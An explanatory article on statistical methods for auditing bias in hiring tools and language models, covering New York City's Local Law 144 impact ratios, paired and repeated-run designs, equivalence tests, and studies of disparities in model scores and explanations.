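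The final study covers 7,909 decisions by three Anthropic models (Haiku, Sonnet and Fable) and Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. Four versions of the prompt asked the model to decide directly, to reason before deciding, to imagine a debate between two reviewers, or to say whether it needed more information. A fifth was as long as the reasoning prompt but didn't ask for reasoning. Of the 40 combinations of model, task and prompt, 32 were above the noise floor in the faulty comparison and 10 in the corrected one.

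Most of those ten are hard to interpret because Llama's repeated outputs were almost identical, leaving hardly any noise to divide by. The main analysis has 34 combinations, 23 of them with a usable noise floor. Their corrected ratios ranged from 0.68 to 2.40, with a median of 0.88. In 11 combinations the ratio was reliably below 1, which is odd, since changing the name shouldn't make scores more consistent than repeating the prompt. The noise floor may have been too high in those cases, for example because some of the repeated runs were two months apart and the model may have changed in between.

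Morla and colleagues also shuffled the six labels within each profile. Shuffling can't change the highest or lowest score for a profile, so the average range stays the same and can't serve as the test statistic. They used the gap between the highest and lowest group averages instead. After the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, four of the 34 combinations were significant, all in hiring:

| Model and prompt | Corrected range ÷ noise floor | Adjusted p-value |
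|---|---|---|
| Sonnet, direct | 0.97 | 0.003 |
| Llama, direct | 0.79 | 0.005 |
| Fable, imagined debate | 0.99 | 0.011 |
| Sonnet, imagined debate | 0.90 | 0.042 |

None of the four had an unusually wide range, and the two combinations whose ranges were reliably above the noise floor were far from significant in the shuffling test. The range measures how far apart the six scores are for each profile, while the shuffling test checks whether the same groups are consistently favoured. A small, consistent preference barely widens the range, and random scatter can widen it without favouring any group.

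White men had the lowest average in all four combinations, 1.4 to 2.7 points out of 100 below the highest group. The direction was similar in two separate halves of the profiles, but the evidence is thin. A fifth combination that narrowly missed significance had Black men lowest, with a larger gap of 4.5 points. The number of significant results also depends on the correction. Morla and colleagues changed which tests they counted after seeing that some used overlapping data. Their original plan would have produced six, and a stricter procedure would have produced three.

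### Repeated runs and shared prompts

The standard errors above assume that every output is independent. Ten runs on one résumé are not ten résumés. Suppose that in the shift case, 64 of each group's variance of 100 is between résumés and 36 is between runs. An auditor who scores 100 résumés per group ten times each has 1,000 outputs per group, but the variance of each group's average is

64/100 + 36/1,000 = 0.68,

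compared with 0.10 for 1,000 different résumés. The expected z falls from 6.7 to 2.6, and the 1,000 outputs are worth about 150 independent ones. More runs would barely help, because they shrink only the second term.

Outputs from the same prompt template also tend to be alike. If each group's 1,000 outputs come from 20 templates of its own, and templates account for 5% of the variance, the effective sample size per group is 1,000/(1 + 49 × 0.05), or about 290. Using the same templates for both groups cancels much of the variation between templates, but the disparity itself may vary from one template to another. A simple and safe approach is to calculate the gap for each template and treat the 20 gaps as the data.

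Repeated runs are still useful because they show how much of the variation is noise. In AgentFairBench, the chance of detecting a shift of half a noise standard deviation against one group was 66% with 24 profiles run twice, and 97% with either 50 profiles run twice or 36 run three times. The two larger designs need about the same number of runs, but Morla and colleagues prefer the one with 36 profiles because it measures the noise better. Repeats are needed even at temperature zero. A local model gave two different decisions when Morla and colleagues sent it the same request three times at that setting.

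### Paired inputs

Name-swapping audits need far fewer inputs if the analysis keeps the pairs together. The variance of the difference within a pair is

s_A² + s_B² − 2r s_A s_B,

where r is the correlation between the two versions' scores. If r is 0.9 in the shift case, the differences have a standard deviation of 4.5 points, and about 20 pairs are enough for an 80% chance of detecting the gap, instead of 175 people per group. In the upper-tail case, a test of the mean would need about 1,500 pairs instead of 13,000 people per group.

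For yes-or-no decisions, McNemar's test uses only the pairs that disagree. In the audit by Gao and colleagues, 953 pairs favoured the White-named candidate and 443 the Black-named one, so

z = (953 − 443)/√(953 + 443) = 13.7.

An auditor who shuffles labels in a paired audit should swap them within pairs. Shuffling across all inputs would treat differences between résumés as noise and lose the advantage of pairing.

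### Small groups

The size of the smaller group limits how small a disparity an audit can detect. With 1,000 people from A and 50 from B, the smallest d that an audit has an 80% chance of detecting is 0.41. Having a million people from A would lower that only to 0.40. With only 20 people from B, the smallest detectable d is 0.63, twice the disparity in the shift case. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* calls the region below such limits a "no-power zone", where a group is too small for the data to reject fairness. Groups defined by a combination of characteristics quickly become this small. Lum and colleagues note that in a widely used dataset of nearly 49,000 Americans, some groups defined by race and gender have fewer than 50 members.

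Tail shares are even harder to estimate from a small group. If none of B's 50 members scores above 70, the true share could still be as high as 6%, well above A's 2.3%, so the auditor can't tell whether B is shut out of the top or over-represented there. Dropping small groups from the audit avoids unreliable numbers, but it also leaves out people who may be treated badly. When the auditor writes the inputs, creating more for these groups is better than dropping them.

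### Can an audit show that there is no material disparity?

Almost any disparity is non-significant in a small enough sample, so a non-significant result doesn't show that groups are treated alike. In a huge sample, even a trivial gap becomes significant. Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, recommend equivalence tests, which drug regulators use to establish that a generic medicine works like the original. The auditor first sets a tolerance, then calculates a 90% confidence interval for the disparity. The system passes if the whole interval is within the tolerance and fails if the whole interval is outside it. Otherwise, there is insufficient information to decide.

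With a tolerance of 0.2 for d and 1,000 people per group, the shift case fails because its interval, about 0.23 to 0.37, is entirely above the tolerance. With 200 per group, the interval would run from 0.13 to 0.47, which includes 0.2, so the verdict would be "insufficient information". This seems much more useful than "not significant", and it gives companies a reason to supply more data.

Setting the tolerance is a judgement about consequences. *Guide to Effect Sizes and Confidence Intervals* (Jané, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) advises against taking it from Cohen's benchmarks, and suggests consulting experts, weighing costs and benefits, or finding the smallest difference that matters to the people affected. Some regulators have already chosen a threshold. The 80% ratio translates to a tolerance of 0.8 to 1.25 for the ratio of two groups' pass rates, and Colorado's draft insurance rules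 use a 5% difference in price.

Huang and Hooker fix the tolerance, the sample and the method before looking at the data. They also point out that the usual standard errors can be badly wrong in regressions that adjust for legitimate factors. A pricing algorithm always gives the same profile the same price, so whatever the regression leaves unexplained isn't random noise. For 34 Illinois car insurers, the correct standard errors differed from the usual ones by a factor of up to 2.6 in either direction.

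Showing that a disparity is small takes a lot of data. If two groups are identical, an 80% chance of showing that d is within 0.1 of zero requires about 1,700 people per group. Huang and Hooker's sample-size formula gives about 1,200 because it allows for the estimate missing the 0.1 tolerance on only one side. When the true gap is zero, the estimate can miss on either side, so 1,200 people per group give only about a 60% chance.

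A pass also applies only to the statistic the auditor tested. With 1,000 people per group, the upper-tail case would pass with a tolerance of 0.2 for d, because the interval for d runs from −0.04 to 0.11. To rule out a disparity among top scorers, the auditor has to set a tolerance for the tail itself, such as a ratio between 0.8 and 1.25 for the groups' shares above a cut-off. If the groups are identical, the auditor needs about 340 people per group for an 80% chance of showing that the ratio is in this range at a cut-off of 50, and about 15,000 at a cut-off of 70.

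## What have the metrics found in audits of AI systems?

New York City has tried two statistics for auditing the same kind of tool. Its Local Law 144 of 2021 bars employers from using automated tools to screen job candidates unless an independent auditor has checked the tool for bias within the past year. For tools that select candidates, the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) told auditors to calculate the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group. Tools that only give scores have no selection rate, so DCWP needed another statistic for them.

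### From means to the median

The first draft of the rule, from September 2022, compared averages. Morgan Lewis' *New York City Proposes New Rules to Clarify Law* (2022), a law firm's summary, quotes a definition that amounts to

impact ratio = group's average score / highest-scoring group's average score.

DCWP replaced this formula in a second draft that December, and DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) kept the replacement. The auditor finds the median score of all applicants together, then calculates each group's scoring rate, the share of its members who score above that median:

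impact ratio = group's scoring rate / highest scoring rate of any group.

The ratio of means is flawed because it depends on where the scale starts. In the shift case, the means are 47 and 50, so the ratio is 0.94. If the developer subtracted 40 points from every score, the means would be 7 and 10 and the ratio would fall to 0.70, although the ranking and the gap between the groups would not change. Adding 200 points instead would raise the ratio to 0.99. A developer could therefore change whether a system passes the audit by adding or subtracting a constant from every score.

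On the usual scale of 0 to 100, the first formula was also very lenient. The law sets no minimum ratio, but most readers apply the regulators' 80% threshold. With group A's mean at 50 and both standard deviations at 10, the ratio of means falls below 0.8 only if B's mean is below 40, a d of more than 1.0. With equal-sized groups, the median formula gives a ratio below 0.8 once d exceeds 0.28. The shift case, with a d of 0.3, has a median ratio of 0.79.

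The median formula doesn't depend on where the scale starts, but when many candidates have the same score, the result can depend on whether scores equal to the median count. The rule counts only people above the median, while the formula that Filippi and colleagues give for the rule also counts people at the median. In the earlier example of a judge's grades, the median is 8. The share of answers graded above 8 is 30% for group A and 25% for group B, so the impact ratio is 0.83. If grades of exactly 8 count too, both shares are 70% and the ratio is 1.

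A different problem is that small groups can have low impact ratios by chance. DCWP illustrates the formula with 168 applicants whom a tool has scored for "culture fit". Women's impact ratio is 0.82, but Asian women's is 0.33, because only 3 of the 12 score above the median. Two of the example's 14 combinations of sex and ethnicity have just four members each. Even if scores were unrelated to group membership, there would be about a 53% chance that at least one of those two groups had no more than one member above the median, which would give it an impact ratio of 0.5 or lower.

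The rule lets auditors leave out the impact ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. This exemption doesn't cover the four people in the example, who are 2.4% of the sample. But in a sample as large as the 77,460 candidates that Filippi and colleagues studied, an auditor could leave out a group of 1,500 people, which is large enough for a precise estimate. A minimum number of people would make more sense than a minimum percentage.

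Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, argue that the city should drop the exemption because it leaves out groups that the law should protect. In their census figures, men and women of two or more races each make up less than 2% of New Yorkers, and Native American and Pacific Islander groups are far smaller.

### Two ratios that cover every cut-off

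Filippi and colleagues object that both of the city's formulas miss differences away from the centre of the distribution. They propose calculating the impact ratio at every possible cut-off and then summarizing the results. If a cut-off rejects a share p of all candidates, and Q(p) is the score at that cut-off, group i's ratio is

R_i(p) = P(S ≥ Q(p) | i) / max_j P(S ≥ Q(p) | j),

where the denominator is the pass rate of whichever group does best at that cut-off. The first summary, AucDI, is the average ratio:

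AucDI_i = ∫ R_i(p) π(p) dp.

The second, PfDI, is the share of cut-offs at which the group's ratio is at least 0.8:

PfDI_i = ∫ 1[R_i(p) ≥ 0.8] π(p) dp,

where 1[…] equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The weights π(p) can reflect which cut-offs an employer is likely to use, but Filippi and colleagues weight all values of p equally in their tests. They treat a result below 0.8 on either measure as a warning, while acknowledging that other thresholds are possible.

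With equal weights and groups of equal size, the worked cases give the following ratios for the group that does worse at high cut-offs, which is A in the spread case and B in the other two:

| | Shift case | Spread case | Upper-tail case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio of means | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Median ratio | 0.79 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| AucDI | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| PfDI | 0.47 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Ratio at a cut-off of 70 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.27 |

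The new measures detect some disparity in the spread and upper-tail cases, where their values are below 1. But they trigger a warning only in the shift case, where the median ratio already does. At a cut-off of 70, the values in all three cases are far below 0.8. The new measures trigger so few warnings because they average over all cut-offs, which gives little weight to the few that only the best candidates pass.

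Weighting each pass rate by how likely an employer is to use it solves this. If an employer never passes more than a fifth of candidates, and every share up to that limit is equally likely, AucDI falls to 0.57 in the shift case, 0.62 in the spread case and 0.70 in the upper-tail case, and all three produce a warning. Filippi and colleagues say that good weights could greatly improve the measures.

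Their own simulated examples involve bigger disparities. The first is a more extreme version of the spread case, in which one group's standard deviation falls from 10 towards 1 while the other's rises from 10 towards 19. The ratio of means and the median ratio stay at 1. AucDI and PfDI fall steadily, and when the spreads are very different, PfDI gives a warning for both groups because each does badly over a wide range of cut-offs.

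In the second example, group A's scores cluster around 50, while group B's cluster around 20 and 80. A low cut-off rejects mostly members of B and a high one passes mostly members of B, but both of the city's formulas again give 1.

The third example resembles the upper-tail case. Both groups have a lower cluster around 30, but A's upper cluster is around 70 and B's is around 80. The median falls between the clusters, so the median ratio is close to 1. If the clusters are equally large, the means are 50 and 55, a ratio of 0.91. AucDI and PfDI both give a warning for A, because the disparity affects the top half of the candidates instead of the top 7%.

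### Ten models that scored real candidates

In the real recruitment data, Filippi and colleagues checked each of the company's ten models for disparities by gender and by ethnicity, which makes 20 settings. They expected the median and the company's cut-off of 50 to give similar results, since 50 is the middle of the scale. In 16 settings, the two did agree on which groups were below 0.8. In the other four, all of them comparisons by ethnicity, they disagreed about one group:

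| Model and group | Ratio of means | Median ratio | Ratio at the real cut-off | AucDI | PfDI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor 1, Black | 0.86 | 0.8005 | 0.786 | 0.76 | 0.50 |
| Predictor 2, Asian | 0.93 | 0.799 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| Predictor 3, two or more ethnicities | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.65 |
| Predictor 5, two or more ethnicities | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.66 |

In three of the four settings, the ratio was below 0.8 only at the company's cut-off. For predictor 1, the two ratios are on opposite sides of 0.8 but differ by less than 0.015. Predictors 3 and 5 are better evidence because their two ratios differ by about 0.10.

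Predictor 2 shows the opposite error. Its median ratio is just low enough for a warning, but the ratio at the company's cut-off is 0.91, well above the warning level. Most candidates probably passed that cut-off, since ratios of pass rates tend towards 1 when nearly everybody passes.

In the full results for these four settings, four groups passed the company's cut-off at less than 0.8 times the top group's rate: the three in the table and Black candidates under predictor 3. The ratio of means flagged none of them. Its lowest value was 0.84, for Black candidates under predictor 3, whose pass rate was only 0.70 times the top group's. The median ratio flagged one of the four and gave one false alarm. AucDI flagged two with no false alarms, and PfDI flagged all four but also flagged three groups that were above 0.8 at the cut-off.

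The researchers published these four settings because the median ratio disagreed with the ratio at the cut-off in each, so this comparison is biased against the median ratio. PfDI's extra warnings may also be useful to others. For example, Asian candidates scored by predictor 2 had ratios below 0.8 at half of all possible cut-offs, which would matter to an employer with a stricter pass mark. For this company, though, the ratio at 50 was the relevant number, and Filippi and colleagues agree that an auditor who knows the cut-off should use the ratio at that cut-off.

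They suggest testing for differences with the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, but they don't apply it to the recruitment data. They also don't report standardized mean differences or variance ratios, so the study can't show whether those would have worked better than the impact ratios.

All four researchers worked for Holistic AI, a company that sells audits and could benefit from rules that require more elaborate ones. In a January 2023 comment to the city, listed in DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*, Holistic AI warned that distributions with two peaks could make the formula for scores give misleading results. The final rule kept the median. Readers can easily check the simulated examples by calculation, so the company's interest matters little there, but they have to trust the researchers about the recruitment data.

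### What do the published audits show?

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, in *Auditing the Audits*, collected every audit under the law that they could find between July 2023, when the law took effect, and November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, and 53% of the audits had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. All of these low ratios were for ethnic groups or combinations of ethnicity and sex, not for sex alone.

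*Null Compliance* (2024), an earlier study, seems to give a much more favourable picture. For the study, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports. After removing duplicates, the researchers had 386 impact ratios, of which nine (2.3%) were below 0.8.

The studies' results differ less than they appear to, because one counts audits and the other counts ratios. A complete audit has 23 ratios: two for sex, seven for ethnicity and 14 for combinations of the two. If each ratio had an independent 2.3% chance of being below 0.8, about 42% of audits would contain at least one low ratio. The ratios in an audit aren't independent, but the calculation shows how half of audits can have a low ratio even when nearly all ratios are fine. Some of the low ratios are probably noise, because the rule compares every group with the best-performing group.

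The published audits may also be unrepresentative. *Null Compliance* cites interviews in which auditors said many tools on the market, perhaps most, have ratios below 0.8. Several said clients had paid for an audit and then chosen not to publish it. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their software, so a missing audit doesn't prove that an employer broke the law.

Gerchick and colleagues call the median an unrealistic threshold because employers choose their own. They recommend measuring disparities throughout the distribution of scores. Some reports already gave results for the same tool and data at several thresholds, and the selection rates changed with the threshold in only some of these reports.

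The rule lets auditors pool data from several employers, which makes the mismatch between the median and real cut-offs worse. If one employer's applicants are much stronger than the rest of the pool, nearly all of them might score above the pooled median, and auditors would learn little from the ratio about whom that employer rejects.

Other problems would affect any statistic. One auditor filled in applicants' scores with a random-number generator, and such scores can't reveal any disparity in the real tool. Also, 54% of audits had an impact ratio above 1, which is impossible under the rule's definition. Auditors had interpreted the comparison group differently, for example when deciding which groups to include.

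Missing data are even more common. In 83% of audits, the tool had scored some people whose sex or ethnicity the auditor didn't know. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter by assuming that all x unknown people belonged to one group. If that group has n known members, k of whom passed, its true pass rate is between

k/(n + x) and (k + x)/(n + x).

In the city's "culture fit" example, 34 of 76 women score above the median, and 15 people are missing from the table. If all 15 were women, the women's impact ratio, reported as 0.82, could range from 0.69 to 0.99, depending on how many of the 15 scored above the median. In the published audits, this method gives a lower limit below 0.8 for 70% of the ratios. That is the worst case. If the people whose group is unknown have the same mix of groups as everyone else, the figure falls to 28%. Still, for many of these audits, not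 knowing who is in each group may matter as much as the choice of statistic.

We can't use the published audits to repeat Filippi and colleagues' comparison, because the rule requires employers to publish the number of applicants, the scoring rate and the impact ratio for each group, but not the mean, the spread or the full distribution of scores. We can't tell from those figures how many tools would have passed under the first draft, or how many have disparities only among their top scorers.

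The city has done little to check the audits. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarizes a review by the New York State Comptroller, who called enforcement "ineffective". The city's enforcement agency, DCWP, examined 32 published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. DCWP agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations. But better enforcement would only make employers follow the existing rule, and an audit can comply with that rule even if it reports very low impact ratios.

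### Language models: one data set, two answers

In several of the language-model audits already described, including AgentFairBench and the study of GPT-3.5's résumé scores, the findings depended on the statistic. They differed because the statistics measured different things, such as the average gap versus the gap at one cut-off, or a consistent preference for one group versus instability that affects everybody.

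The prompt can also change an audit's result. In *Position*, Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth (2026) had Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, write about Christian and Muslim men and women in four occupations. They collected 3,200 texts using four kinds of prompt. Across all prompts, the gaps between the highest and lowest of the four groups were small, at most about six percentage points on any measure. But stereotyped words appeared in more than 5% of every group's texts when the model continued a story, and in less than 5% when it wrote a personnel memo.

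These two results measure different things, although the researchers present them as opposite fairness verdicts. A rate above 5% for every group shows that stereotypes are common in the stories, but it doesn't show that they are more common for one group than for another. The rates are also imprecise because each is based on about 200 texts. At a true rate of 5%, chance typically moves such an estimate by 1.5 percentage points. The experiment still supports reporting results separately for each kind of prompt, since pooling them hid the difference between stories and memos.

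### Unequal explanations

A model can also explain the same decision differently to different people. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (Veldanda, 2026) tested this with 80 scenarios about hiring, medical triage, credit and legal risk. Each scenario had two versions that differed only in a demographic detail, usually conveyed by a name. The prompt stated the decision, and the model only had to explain it. Five models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet, explained both versions of each scenario, giving 400 pairs of explanations.

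Veldanda compared the explanations in each pair on eight measures. Four of them gave these differences:

| Difference within a pair | Mean | Median | Reported d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length (words) | 29.9 | 13.5 | 0.46 |
| Number of distinct reasons | 3.7 | 2.0 | 0.77 |
| Sentiment (scale of −1 to 1) | 0.36 | 0.08 | 0.68 |
| Reading level (school grades) | 2.0 | 1.3 | 0.86 |

The means are well above the medians on all eight measures, so a minority of pairs had very large differences. Half of the pairs differed in length by 13.5 words or less, but the mean difference was 29.9 words. Qwen3 32B sometimes wrote fewer than ten words for one person and several paragraphs for the other. Its average difference was 74 words, compared with 12.6 for Llama 3.3 70B. Since each model contributed 80 pairs, Qwen3 accounts for about half of the overall mean. Someone who saw only that mean might wrongly conclude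 that all five models typically had gaps of about 30 words.

Veldanda reports that the disparities on all eight measures are statistically significant, with p-values below 10⁻⁶². But this is nearly meaningless, because the study defines the disparity in a pair as

Δ = |measure for version A − measure for version B|.

Like a distance between two distributions, Δ can't be negative, so a test of whether it is typically above zero will almost always find that it is. With 400 pairs and no exact ties, the smallest p-value that Veldanda's test can produce is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁶⁷. The published p-values for sentiment, reading level and variety of vocabulary equal that minimum after the study's correction for multiple tests, so they show only that the two explanations in a pair were practically never identical.

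The reported d has a similar problem. It is the mean of Δ divided by the standard deviation of Δ, not a difference between two groups' means. If names had no consistent effect and the differences within pairs were normally distributed noise around zero, the absolute differences would have a mean of 0.80 and a standard deviation of 0.60, both measured in standard deviations of that noise. Noise alone would therefore produce a d of 1.32, a very large effect by Cohen's benchmarks. Multiplying every difference by ten wouldn't change this d, so it can't show whether a disparity is large or small. Length has the lowest d of the eight measures mainly because a few extreme pairs inflate the standard deviation.

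A fairer test would compare the differences with a noise floor, such as the differences between explanations for two names from the same group. Running each model at a temperature of zero doesn't remove the need for this comparison, because changing any name may alter the wording of the whole explanation.

The signed differences, which Veldanda also reports, are much more informative. Because differences in opposite directions cancel out, they show whether one group consistently gets longer or more detailed explanations. The study gives 25 signed differences, on five measures for each of five demographic comparisons. Four are significant at the 5% level, compared with about one expected by chance. Explanations for women averaged 17.3 more words and 1.25 more reasons than those for men. Explanations for Muslims averaged 1.55 fewer reasons than those for Christians and were about half a school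 grade harder to read.

None of the signed differences by race was significant. For example, explanations for racial minorities were on average only 2.2 words shorter than those for White people. But the absolute differences by race were "significant" on every measure, as they were in every other comparison. The evidence of a consistent disparity is therefore limited to gender and religion, and the religion results come from only eight scenarios.

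Veldanda also tested whether instructions could reduce the differences in Qwen3 and GPT-OSS 120B, the two models where they were largest. One instruction was to ignore personal characteristics, and the other was to give everybody equally detailed and respectful explanations. Comparing absolute differences with and without an instruction is sounder than comparing them with zero, because noise affects both sides of the comparison. Neither instruction significantly reduced the differences in length, sentiment or reading level. Both reduced, by 78% to 95%, the differences in how much an explanation changed when the model had to justify the opposite decision. Veldanda acknowledges that this could mean the explanations became either more consistent or equally generic for everyone.
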